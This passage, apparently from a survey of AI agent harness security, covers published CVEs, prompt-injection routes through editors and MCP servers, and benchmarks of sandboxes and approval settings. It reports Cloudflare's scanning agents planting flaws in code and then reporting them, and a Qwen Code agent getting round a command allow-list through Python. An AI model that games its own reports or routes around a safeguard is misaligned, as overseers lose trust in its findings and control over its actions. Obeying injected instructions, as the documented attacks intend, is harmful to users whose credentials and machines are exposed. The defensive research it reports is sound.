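Wang and colleagues found their projects by searching GitHub for the lines of code that load each framework. AgentFlow took a median of about 14 seconds per project. Kapner and colleagues found their repositories through GitHub topics, public lists and plugin marketplaces. Neither team needed a vendor's permission to read the code.

Standard formats make open components easy to scan. Manifests are machine-readable, and files such as `SKILL.md` have the same name and layout in thousands of repositories, so one scanning rule works on all of them. When a maintainer fixes a flaw, the public patch shows where it was, and the advisory lists the affected versions.

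An outsider may have only a compiled program or a web address for a closed component. The vendor can run all of these scans on its own code but doesn't have to publish the results.

Attackers can read open code too. By comparing the code before and after a patch, they can work out the flaw and then look for the many projects that haven't updated. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ability they test, judging whether a known flaw is reachable in a given project, could also help attackers choose targets.

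### AI systems that search for new flaws

Scanners that match known flaws can only detect flaws that somebody has already found. AI systems now do much of this work, and some companies are reconsidering whether to publish their code. In April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com closed the source of its main product after five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argued that anyone can now point an AI system at a public codebase and search it systematically. He compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". But, as the Linux news site It's FOSS points out, the production code had already diverged from the public version, so an attacker who read the repository was studying a partly different program.

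Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, decided to keep its code open. Its team had used GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix a large number of hidden flaws in that code. It also argues that AI systems don't need source code to find flaws, because they can examine compiled programs and test web services from the outside. Source code probably still makes flaws easier to find, but Pumfleet gives no figures for how much easier.

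The owner of private code can search it just as thoroughly. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company ran AI agents over 128 of its code repositories. The agents reported 20,799 possible flaws, and about 12,057 remained after a separate agent tried to disprove each one. Cloudflare added findings from another system, then removed duplicates and reports that were misdirected or low-risk, which left 7,245 for its engineers to act on.

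Those checks were necessary because the agents sometimes edited the code to make their own attack work, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare now requires a test that demonstrates each flaw on the original code. It also gave the agents Semgrep, a static analyser, but in a month of runs they never used it and instead read and ran the code themselves. A single run of an early version found only about half of the flaws that repeated runs found. Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many remain, because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

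An AI scanner that reports nothing may have missed a flaw for reasons largely unrelated to its model. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for an empty report: the code is sound, the model analyzed the flawed code and classified it as safe, or the flaw was lost before or after the model's analysis. The report usually looks the same in all three cases.

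Evron studied the third explanation in 12 open-source scanning harnesses, two of which Evron helps to maintain, and identified 13 kinds of step at which a scan can miss a real flaw. Some harnesses chose files by their extension and skipped the rest. Others treated a function as unused because only a framework called it, stopped at a size limit, or interpreted a badly formatted model answer as "no vulnerability". In one test, six harnesses dropped the same flawed file before their model could read its code, and only one of the six recorded this in its report.

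The test covered only the steps that select files, and a model with its own file tools might have recovered the missing code. Evron didn't measure how often such losses happen in real projects, and maintainers have since fixed many of them. The results still matter for skills, because a skill's main file is written in Markdown. The version of Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review that Evron examined omitted all findings in Markdown files from the comment that human reviewers read, although it kept them in a separate results file.

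The scanners' selection rules are public too, so an attacker can read them and arrange a malicious component's files to avoid selection.

### Is open source really more vulnerable?

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, distinguish between a system's security, exposure and risk, which people often confuse. They define security by the number and severity of the system's flaws, exposure as the likelihood of a successful attack, and risk as that likelihood combined with the damage an attack would do. Publishing the source adds no flaws, so security stays the same at first, but exposure rises because the existing flaws become easier to find.

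They expect openness to improve security in the long run because users can find and fix flaws themselves, and programmers take more care when strangers can read their work. They also cite research from 2001 suggesting that patches for open software came out almost twice as fast. But they concede that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will read it. The feature behind Log4Shell was in public code for eight years, and the AI model Claude Mythos recently found a 27-year-old flaw in the open-source operating system OpenBSD.

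If open components have more recorded flaws, that may be because more people inspect them. Cloudflare's 7,245 findings illustrate this, since a company that repairs its own private code has little need to publish CVEs. A clean record can also mean that nobody has looked. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) repeats an estimate that custom Java applications contain five to ten vulnerabilities per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 20,000-line library would have 10 to 20, so if none are recorded, it is more likely that the library hasn't been inspected than that it has no flaws.

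AI may widen this gap in inspection. Al-Sakran (2026) reports in *Welcome to the strip mining era of open source security* that Metabase, an open-source data company, used to receive about ten security reports a month, most of them trivial or mistaken. He expects large-scale AI scanning to uncover many flaws in any software whose source code is public. The number of recorded flaws would then rise sharply even in code that hasn't changed.

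Wide use also inflates the counts of flaws and alerts. Researchers and attackers get more from a flaw in a popular package, so they search there first. Each project that reuses the package then adds to the count of alerts. Log4Shell was one flaw in Log4j with one main CVE, but a composition scanner could flag each of the thousands of packages that depended on Log4j.

There is also a serious argument that much open code is worse than closed code. Anyone can publish a package or a skill, many maintainers are unpaid, and often nobody else reviews their work. A company can require reviews and tests, and has paying customers to lose. Hoepman and Jacobs reply that such faults come from how people develop the software, and that the same programmers would make the same mistakes in closed code. They point to the voting-machine maker Diebold, whose closed code leaked and contained serious errors. This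 is a good defence of publishing source code, but it is less help to someone choosing between a hobbyist's package and a vendor's product, who needs to know how good the code is, whatever the cause.

The evidence comparing open and closed software is old and inconclusive. Schryen (2009) examined the published vulnerabilities of 17 software packages in *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software*. In half of the comparisons, new vulnerabilities appeared at shorter intervals in the open software, and in the other half there was no difference. The severity of the flaws did not differ significantly. Shorter intervals could result from closer inspection, wider use or worse code. The packages were also large, established programs, so the results are weak evidence about small npm packages.

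Counts of CVEs can't settle the matter, because a flaw enters the record only if somebody finds it and somebody publishes it:

recorded flaws = actual flaws × share found × share published

Suppose an open program has 100 flaws, people find 40% of them, and 90% of those become CVEs. That program has 36 CVEs. Suppose a closed program has 200 flaws, but people find only 20% of them and publish a quarter of those as CVEs. It has 10 CVEs, less than a third as many, despite having twice as many flaws. These numbers are invented, but real CVE counts are also hard to compare, because openness can change both the share of flaws found and the share published, and nobody knows the actual number of flaws.

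A fairer test would give the same reviewers equal time with the source code of similar open and closed programs, which would require the closed vendors to cooperate. Hardly any closed skills exist to compare with open ones, since installing a skill normally means copying files that anyone can read. Harnesses allow a closer comparison because open and closed ones do much the same job.

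## Which vulnerabilities have been found in harness programs themselves?

A harness runs an agent and enforces the limits on what the agent may do. An attacker who gets in through a flaw in the harness can therefore also switch off the protections that would have contained the damage. Most of the flaws found so far are of kinds that programmers have known about for decades.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model software. The most common label, with 24 uses, was code injection, in which a program runs outside text as code. Command injection, the flaw in Dana's `check.py`, has two closely related labels, with 22 and 19 uses. Unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored data into live objects and may run code hidden in the data,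 also had 22. The researchers found no class of coding mistake specific to language models. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

Attackers could often reach these flaws in new ways. In a random sample of 100 advisories, Shifat and colleagues linked 18 to prompt injection and 20 to "excessive agency", meaning that the software gave a model more power than was safe. Advisories have no field for either, so a scanner that reads them can report a command injection, but not that a web page could trigger it through the model.

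OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps, has the largest record of vulnerabilities for a single harness. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway (a local service that connects OpenClaw's other parts), 119 concerned the connections to messaging platforms, and 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run. Only 28 concerned plugins and skills, but this is weak evidence about malicious skills because an advisory normally records a flaw in OpenClaw's own code.

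OpenClaw has so many advisories partly because, like other popular packages, it drew a lot of attention. It gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, which attracted researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports. One coordinated audit produced 73 of the advisories.

### Local services that trust any web page

Many harnesses run a small server on the user's machine so that a browser page or an editor can control the agent. The server often listens only on the loopback address, which other computers can't reach, so its developers may trust every connection. But the user's browser, which runs code from every site the user visits, is on the same machine and can reach the server.

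OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253 arose this way. OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the user's stored access token, so a crafted link could deliver the token to an attacker. The attacker still couldn't directly reach a gateway on loopback, but depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that the gateway didn't check which website a connection came from. A malicious page could therefore connect through the victim's browser using the stolen token. OpenClaw managed its approval prompts and sandbox settings through the same interface, so the attacker could turn off the prompts and the sandbox, then run commands on the machine.

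OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. The fix makes the user confirm a new gateway address before the page connects. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation.

In mid-February OpenClaw fixed a related weakness in another part of the program, which accepted a gateway address without enough restrictions, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026). Versions up to 2026.2.24 also let a web page guess the gateway's password without the usual limit on attempts. According to Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4*, that attack worked only if the user had chosen password login and a guessable password.

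The same trust in local connections caused a flaw in the MCP TypeScript SDK, a library for building MCP servers and clients. CVE-2025-66414 let a web page reach a local MCP server through DNS rebinding:

1. The user opens a page on a domain that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker changes the domain's address record so that it points to the user's own machine.
3. The page sends another request to its domain, and the browser delivers it to the local server.
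4. The browser still regards the page and the server as one site, so it lets the page read the reply.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists the flaw as High severity. The library already had a protection against this attack, but versions before 1.24.0 left it off by default (*MCP-38*, 2026). The case therefore falls between a vulnerability and a misconfiguration. A composition scanner would flag any server with an older version of the library, even if its developer had turned the protection on. The attack also works only on a server that accepts web connections. A server the harness starts itself, like the one for Dana's issue tracker, usually exchanges text with the harness directly and has no address that a browser could open.

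### Commands built from untrusted text

Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` lets an agent work with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Before version 2025.12.17, it passed text from the agent straight to Git. Git treats some text as options that change what a command does, so it could read an argument meant to be a branch name as an option. An attacker could exploit this without direct access to the server by placing instructions in a file or web page that would cause the model to supply the harmful argument.

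He et al. classify this flaw, CVE-2025-68144, as a Critical command injection. Anthropic fixed it by checking the arguments before passing them on. The same release fixed CVE-2025-68145, which let the server operate outside the one repository the user had chosen.

The program mcp-remote, which connects a harness to remote MCP servers, has also had a vulnerability. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes CVE-2025-6514, in which a malicious server's reply during login could make mcp-remote run commands on the user's machine without the attacker having to deceive the model.

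He and colleagues searched the CVE database for MCP flaws disclosed up to February 2026 and confirmed 24. In 18, software had failed to check its input properly. Eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in the shared libraries. Although 21 of the 24 were rated High or Critical, the sample is small and people may be more likely to report serious flaws. Such counts can easily go wrong because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip design. Of 108 valid records that matched the keywords, 72 had nothing to do with the Model Context Protocol.

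OpenClaw's command filter failed in a related way. It compared the text of each command with a list of permitted commands, but the computer could interpret that text differently. For example, a command can continue over a line break or use a shortened option name that the filter doesn't recognise. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of bypasses to the filter's reliance on text alone to determine what a command will do. Fixing each bypass separately leaves this design mistake in place and adds an advisory each time, so one mistake can account for many entries in the record.

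### Project files that run before the user agrees

Claude Code's trust dialog is meant to stop a project's code from running until the user accepts the folder. In versions before 1.0.111, a bug let that code run before the user had answered. GitLab's *Claude Code can execute commands prior to the startup trust dialog* (2025) gives the bug, CVE-2025-59536, a severity of 8.8. The user had to start Claude Code in a malicious folder, such as a repository they had downloaded just to look at. Anthropic fixed the bug in 1.0.111. Users with automatic updates received the fix without doing anything, which is a large advantage over the libraries in the registries' history, where each project had to install the fix itself.

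Another flaw arose because Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, at startup. Before reporting its version, Yarn reads configuration files in the current folder, and those files can load plugins. A malicious project could therefore run code before the user had responded to the trust dialog, according to GitLab's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025). The flaw affected only machines with Yarn 3.0 or later and was fixed in Claude Code 1.0.39, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025).

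A static analyser would have had trouble detecting the Yarn flaw. The line in Claude Code requested a version number and included no outside text, and Yarn loaded plugins by design. The danger was that Yarn loaded them before the user had agreed.

### Credentials that reach other processes

A harness holds access tokens for the services it uses and sometimes for its own controls. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw, published in July, in how OpenClaw forwarded messages to its gateway. The model could influence which local address received the message, and OpenClaw sent the gateway's credentials with it, so another program listening at that address could collect them. If that program ran under a different account with fewer rights, the credentials could give it control that the operating system would not otherwise allow.

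Corgea, a security company, says 2026.5.2 is the first stable version with a fix. For users who can't update, it recommends restricting message forwarding. The flaw can be exploited only if the feature is on and less trusted input can reach it. An attacker would need a program on the machine and a way to influence the model.

Agents can expose credentials without any such bug. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested QClaw, a program derived from OpenClaw, with 205 attacks. Of the 14 attacks aimed at credentials, 12 succeeded, by such means as reading password files or the environment variables of a running process. Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate a precise success rate. Many of these attacks used access that the agent already had, so the remedy is to give it less access, and there may be no faulty code to fix.

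### Old editor features and new agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI code editors and their extensions, under the name IDEsaster. They affected products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Cline, and 24 had received CVEs, according to The Hacker News (2025). Marzouk found that several attack methods worked on every AI editor he tested.

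The attacks combined prompt injection with ordinary features of the editor. For example, an editor may fetch a web address named in a file as soon as someone saves the file. This is fairly harmless when a programmer writes the file, but if an agent follows planted instructions to put a password in the address, the editor sends the password to the attacker. The agent only has to edit a file, which it may be allowed to do without asking.

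Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* attributes the problem to editors that were not designed for autonomous agents. IDEsaster has no single severity score or patched version, because each company had to change its own product. Both open and closed products were affected. Some shared the same underlying editor, so the 24 CVEs don't represent 24 unrelated mistakes.

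### Testing whether a flaw can be triggered

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for flaws that an attacker can reach in five open-source agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It maps an agent's parts, possible weaknesses and protections, and looks for paths from outside input to a dangerous operation. Then it runs the agent through a realistic conversation and checks whether the attack succeeds.

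AgentLens found 70 candidate paths and triggered a vulnerability on 44 of them. Twelve of the reported problems have received CVEs. The audit took about 40 minutes per agent. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities. An earlier testing tool, AgentFuzz, found three, and a static analysis tool called Agent Audit found none that Lv and colleagues could validate.

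These results are stronger evidence than a list of suspicious code, but a triggered flaw doesn't always endanger the person running the agent. Lv and colleagues included attacks typed directly by a user, which matter when several people share an agent. A developer working alone would only be attacking their own computer.

### Which protections hold?

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, studied the protections of 40 coding harnesses, 27 of which they classed as open source and 13 as closed. They counted a harness as open if they could read its source, which included Claude Code because they had an unofficial copy of its code, recovered from an npm package. To choose the harnesses, they first narrowed 75 records from GitHub, vendors' materials and security disclosures to 56 separate products. They then kept open harnesses that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, could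 execute code, had been maintained within the past year and offered enough material to assess. For closed harnesses, they required sufficient official documentation.

The study derived ten security mechanisms from these products. Two researchers and three language models rated each mechanism in each harness, which produced 400 ratings. The mechanism was present in 205 cases, but in 109 of these it was off until the user enabled it. It was absent in 83 cases, and the evidence was insufficient or contradictory in 112.

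Zhu and colleagues tested nine of the ten, leaving out audit logging because it only records what happened. They used 23 programming tasks and planted malicious instructions in places such as project documents, tool descriptions and web services. Six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot) attempted the tasks in 2,500 runs, all using the model GLM-5.2. Programs outside the agent's reach checked whether it had done the work and whether each attack had taken effect.

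| Mechanism | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of all actions | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
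| Filter for injected instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms. The list of forbidden commands did well partly because it covered the commands used in the planted attacks.

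Automatic approval is the only mechanism in the table that removes a protection. Turning it on made attacks more successful in all six harnesses. In Claude Code, attack success rose from 43.3% to 100% while task completion fell slightly, so speed was the most a user could gain. With automatic approval off, another language model reviewed each request in place of a person. A human developer might approve more requests than that model did if tired, or fewer if careful.

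Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but also blocked work that needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install a package, and the installation also sent data to an attacker. Cutting off the network prevented both. Read-only mode also blocked some work, since many of the tasks required the agent to save changes.

Some protections worked in one harness and failed in another. Limits on file locations reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. A list of permitted commands reduced it from 93.3% to 18.3% in Qwen Code, but only from 100% to 95% in gptme. In one Qwen Code run, the list blocked a malicious checking program, but the agent then ran the same program through Python, which the list permitted. The agent had already finished the legitimate checks, so it did not need to run the program.

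Zhu and colleagues could test harnesses with and without the filter for injected instructions only in gptme, where it made almost no difference. The filter looks for known attack patterns, but many of the planted instructions resembled ordinary steps in a project's workflow. Marking a project as untrusted helped against the attacks in four of the five harnesses that allowed the comparison, without reducing the work they completed. The fifth, Gemini CLI, refused to start, which prevented both the attacks and the work.

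The results come from one model and from the harnesses with the most confirmed protections, so harnesses with fewer may do worse. They also don't show whether open harnesses are safer than closed ones, because Zhu and colleagues ran no closed product. The only difference they found was in the available evidence. They couldn't determine the status of a protection in 69 of 130 ratings for closed harnesses (53.1%), compared with 43 of 270 for open ones (15.9%). They couldn't establish whether any given closed product had a filter for injected instructions. Buyers often can't check a closed harness's protections either, though those protections may be excellent.

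### The same model in different harnesses

*HarnessRisk*, another benchmark from 2026, measures the harness and the model together. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, divide a harness's work into six phases:

- **Harness configuration:** setting up connections, credentials and security policies.
- **Capability extension:** choosing, installing and updating skills or plugins.
- **Runtime operation:** handling emails, web pages, documents and tool results.
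- **State persistence:** storing memories, preferences and policies for later sessions.
- **Action control:** authorising consequential actions, such as payments or deletions.
- **Incident recovery:** investigating an attack, replacing credentials and undoing the damage.

Bai and colleagues spread their 128 test cases almost evenly over the phases. In each case, a user makes a harmless request over three messages, and something the agent encounters along the way contains an attacker's instruction. They ran every case three times with 14 combinations of model and harness, using simulated services. The harnesses were OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, which are all general-purpose agents, unlike the coding tools Zhu and colleagues tested.

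Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, and the agents completed between 75.0% and 97.6% of the users' tasks. Completing the task was a poor sign of safety. On OpenClaw, 59% of all runs finished the user's task but also let the attack succeed or leave a lasting change, which a user who looked only at the finished work might not have noticed.

The choice of harness made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs on OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot. In one case the model released new credentials to the attacker on OpenClaw but refused on Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where a request came from and who authorised it, though their experiment didn't isolate the cause. Nanobot had the lowest attack success rate for three of the four models tested on all three harnesses,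 while MiniMax M3 had its lowest on Hermes.

Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 31.2%. GPT-5.4 judged all the runs, and its verdict on attack success matched fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample of 360. That is accurate enough to support the large differences between harnesses, but not gaps of a few percentage points.

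Configuration was the weakest phase on all three harnesses. The user had asked the agent to change settings, so the harness had little basis for blocking a harmful change among them. For example, a setup guide for a new connection might include a step that loosens a security policy. An agent that follows the guide would complete the request but leave the harness less secure for every later session.

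## Which configuration mistakes recur in agent harnesses?

Owners of different agent harnesses often leave the same few settings too permissive, as people who configured servers did before them. An attacker can exploit these settings without changing them.

### The precedent in server scripts

Companies that run many servers usually set them up with scripts, a practice called infrastructure as code. The scripts list the programs, accounts and network settings each machine should have, and a tool such as Puppet, Ansible or Chef carries them out. Like a harness's settings files, the scripts are plain text, and many are public.

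Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) read 1,726 Puppet scripts for *The Seven Sins* and identified seven recurring patterns, which they call security smells: administrator rights by default, empty passwords, hard-coded secrets, services that accept connections from any address, comments about known weaknesses, unencrypted web connections and outdated cryptography. They then built a checker and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories. It found 21,201 smells, about 1.4 per script, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords.

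The checker raised few false alarms and missed few of the patterns. Patel's review, also titled *The Seven Sins* (2021), reports average precision and recall of 0.99 on 140 scripts that graduate students had examined by hand. But a smell can be harmless. *IntelliSA* (2026) explains that a smell points to a possible weakness without specifying how anyone would exploit it.

To find out whether developers cared, Rahman, Parnin and Williams reported 1,000 randomly chosen smells to the projects. They received 212 answers, and in 148 of them (70%) the developers agreed to fix the smell. The projects that never answered may have been less concerned. Smells lasted a median of 20 months, and one hard-coded secret lasted 98 months.

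*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work on two more tools and found 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts. Developers agreed with 65 of the 94 reports they answered, almost the same share as before. The study also added two patterns to the list, including downloading software without an integrity check. For example, a script from the OpenStack project turned off the check when installing the web server nginx. An MCP server declared without a version number has a similar weakness.

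### Why the same settings spread

Developers usually write a configuration file by copying a working example and changing the names. Whoever wrote the example wanted it to work for every reader on the first try, so it often leaves out a version number, which would soon be out of date, and a login, which would need extra setup. Each copy repeats these omissions. They can remain for years because a setting that is too loose doesn't break anything, whereas developers notice one that is too strict within minutes.

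There is some evidence of copying among MCP servers. Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that 42.6% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. One family of 319 near-identical services appears to belong to a single project, so not all of the matches are copies by unrelated developers.

Defaults have the same effect on people who write no configuration. According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security guide, commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings. The guide called this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The default is reasonable for instructions typed by the one trusted person who is assumed to control the assistant, but an agent also reads web pages and messages from other people. In the tests by Zhu and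 colleagues, automatic approval made planted attacks more successful in all six harnesses.

### Unpinned servers and broad permissions in 3,171 repositories

In September 2026, Kapner and colleagues measured how often such settings appear in public harness configurations. They found 9,295 candidate repositories and excluded 3,065 with no harness component, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single type of component and fewer than five skills. They removed another 104 because of duplication, failed scans or a later check.

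That left 3,171 repositories. Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two types of components. The other 511 were collections of five or more skills, with nothing else except perhaps an instruction file. The search favoured projects that advertise their agent tooling, so private company setups may look different.

Kapner and colleagues reported six kinds of findings. They classify the first three in the table as security exposures and the others as missing fields or departures from the standard format.

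| Finding | Setups | Share of all 2,660 | Share of setups with that component | Skill collections (of 511) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 with MCP configuration | 0 |
| Broad permission to run programs, in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 with hooks or settings | 0 |
| Broad preapproval requested by a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 with skills | 19 |
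| Subagent with no description | 22 | 0.8% | 2.8% of 773 with subagents | 0 |
| Skill with no opening block | 60 | 2.3% | 3.0% of 1,988 with skills | 18 |
| Skill with an opening block but no description | 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% of 1,988 with skills | 0 |

Some repositories had several findings. 409 setups (15.4%) had at least one security exposure, and 475 (17.9%) had at least one finding of any kind. The figures for collections were 19 (3.7%) and 35 (6.8%).

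The format problems are mostly a nuisance. Claude Code accepts a skill without the opening block that the standard requires, though another harness may not. A missing subagent description can matter more because Claude Code skips the subagent. If its job were to review code for security, the review would not happen.

The 260 setups are one in ten of all setups, but one in four of those with an MCP configuration. The other 1,597 setups have no MCP configuration and couldn't have made this mistake, so one in four is the more useful figure for a team that uses MCP servers and is deciding whether to check its declarations. Neither figure measures the share of agent users at risk, because a repository with one user counts as much as one with thousands.

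By definition, a skill collection contains no MCP configuration, hooks or settings, so zeros such as the one for unpinned servers don't show that skill authors are more careful. Setups and collections can be compared on skill preapproval, which occurs in 5.1% of setups with skills and 3.7% of collections.

Before exclusions, the scanner found 961 unpinned MCP declarations in 272 repositories and 872 broad skill preapprovals in 120. The two mistakes look almost equally common by number of findings, but unpinned declarations affect more than twice as many repositories.

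### What two of these lines permit

Dana's setup contains both of the main mistakes. Her MCP configuration might read:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@tracker/server"]
    }
  }
}
```

The declaration doesn't specify a version, so whoever controls the package `@tracker/server` decides which code runs on Dana's machine. A colleague who sets up a new laptop from the same file may also get a different version from hers.

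The configuration line causes harm only if a bad version is published, Dana's machine fetches it and her harness starts the server. The publisher could release a bad version by mistake, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account could release one. The harness's approval prompts then offer little protection, because they cover only the agent's requests to the server, and the server can read Dana's files even when the agent requests nothing. Adding a version number to the package name would keep the server at one version, though its dependencies could still change.

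Her permission settings might read:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(python:*)"]
  }
}
```

If a user lets an agent run every command that begins with `python` without approval, that includes `python -c`, which runs code written in the command itself. The agent can therefore write a new program and run it without asking, even if the user only meant to allow commands such as `python check.py`. A separate rule against the deletion command `rm` wouldn't help much, because Python can delete files too.

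This permission becomes dangerous when the agent makes a mistake or follows instructions that an outsider planted. The damage depends on which files and passwords the program can reach, so a sandbox can make the permission fairly safe. Dana could approve only `python scripts/check.py`, but that would help only if the agent couldn't also edit `check.py`.

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field adds permissions but does not limit which tools the skill may use, although its name suggests that it does. The added permissions last for the turn in which the agent uses the skill and end with the user's next message. The user's own rules that require approval for a tool or block it still apply. Other harnesses may treat the field differently or ignore it.

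The effect of a setting can change between versions of the same harness. Claude Code has a mode called `bypassPermissions` that skips approval prompts. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored that setting in a project's own files. A downloaded repository that turns on this mode could therefore be dangerous on an older installation, even though the setting does nothing on a newer one.

### From 678 flagged setups to 475

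Kapner and colleagues' scanner originally flagged 678 setups, more than a quarter of the total. They reached their final figure in three steps:

| Stage | Setups flagged | Share of 2,660 |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 rules | 678 | 25.5% |
| Only the six reported rules | 503 | 18.9% |
| After correcting the mistake over `find` | 488 | 18.3% |
| After reviewing the context | 475 | 17.9% |

The choice of rules accounts for 175 of the 203 setups that dropped out. To be included, a rule needed at least 50 findings that a second script could check, 97% agreement between the scanner and that script, and a review that kept at least 80% of the cases. These requirements make the count more reliable, but they exclude mistakes that are rare or hard to judge. The 17.9% is therefore the share of setups with one of six easily recognised findings, and the share with any configuration mistake could be much higher.

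The review of context removed only 13 setups, such as test files, templates meant to be filled in, and packages from the project itself instead of a registry.

The second script downloaded the flagged repositories again and tested each finding independently. It confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings for which it reached a result, or 98.7%. But the same team wrote both scripts, so their agreement can't reveal a mistaken assumption built into both, such as that a wildcard permission for `find` lets an agent run any program.

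Agreement was much lower when a case required judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 decided whether the disputed findings were real problems, and one of the researchers also reviewed the cases by hand. The researcher agreed with the recorded result in 93.3% of the 743 cases that could be matched, but in only 70.7% of the 157 cases that the model had to judge. The kappa score for those 157 cases was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The disputed cases hardly affect the total, which would range from 474 setups if all of them were rejected to 488 if all were accepted.

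Nobody checked a sample of unflagged setups, so the number of missed mistakes is unknown. The rules also leave out some build tools and Git permissions that can run code.

Kapner and colleagues tried a more ambitious rule that searched across components for a path from a stored credential to the network, which could indicate a leak. It flagged six repositories, all false positives. One contained code that counted a model's text tokens, which the rule mistook for access tokens. The other five used a key with the service that had issued it, as intended. Showing a leak would have required evidence that the secret itself went somewhere it shouldn't.

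Another experimental rule looked for references to files that didn't exist. It flagged 33.1% of setups and 64.0% of skill collections, far more than the six reported rules together. In a sample of 112 alerts, however, an automated classification labeled 42 as references to files that the agent was supposed to create, so including this rule would have inflated the headline figure.

### Faults in instruction files

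*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count of faults in instruction files. The study drew six common faults from 14 articles about writing such files, then checked for them in 100 popular open-source projects. Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one.

| Fault | Files |
|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that an automatic checker can already enforce | 58 |
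| Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Includes instructions for rare tasks, which belong in a skill | 29 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 |
| Contains instructions that contradict each other | 16 |
| Mentions another document without explaining its purpose | 14 |

The researchers found the long files and the unchanged files by counting. They used a language model to search for the other four faults, and one researcher checked the results. Contradictions were the hardest to detect. The model flagged 28 files as contradictory, and the researcher rejected 12 of them.

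Most of these faults waste space in the model's context or make the agent less useful, so it would be wrong to count the 91 projects as insecure. The study even excluded the most obvious security fault, secret keys written into the file, because it isn't specific to coding agents.

Contradictions can still affect safety. For example, a file might contain one instruction to ask before publishing a release and another to publish as soon as the tests pass. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude may pick one of two conflicting rules arbitrarily. About four in five files with contradictions were also over the length limit, perhaps because conflicts are harder to notice in a long file.

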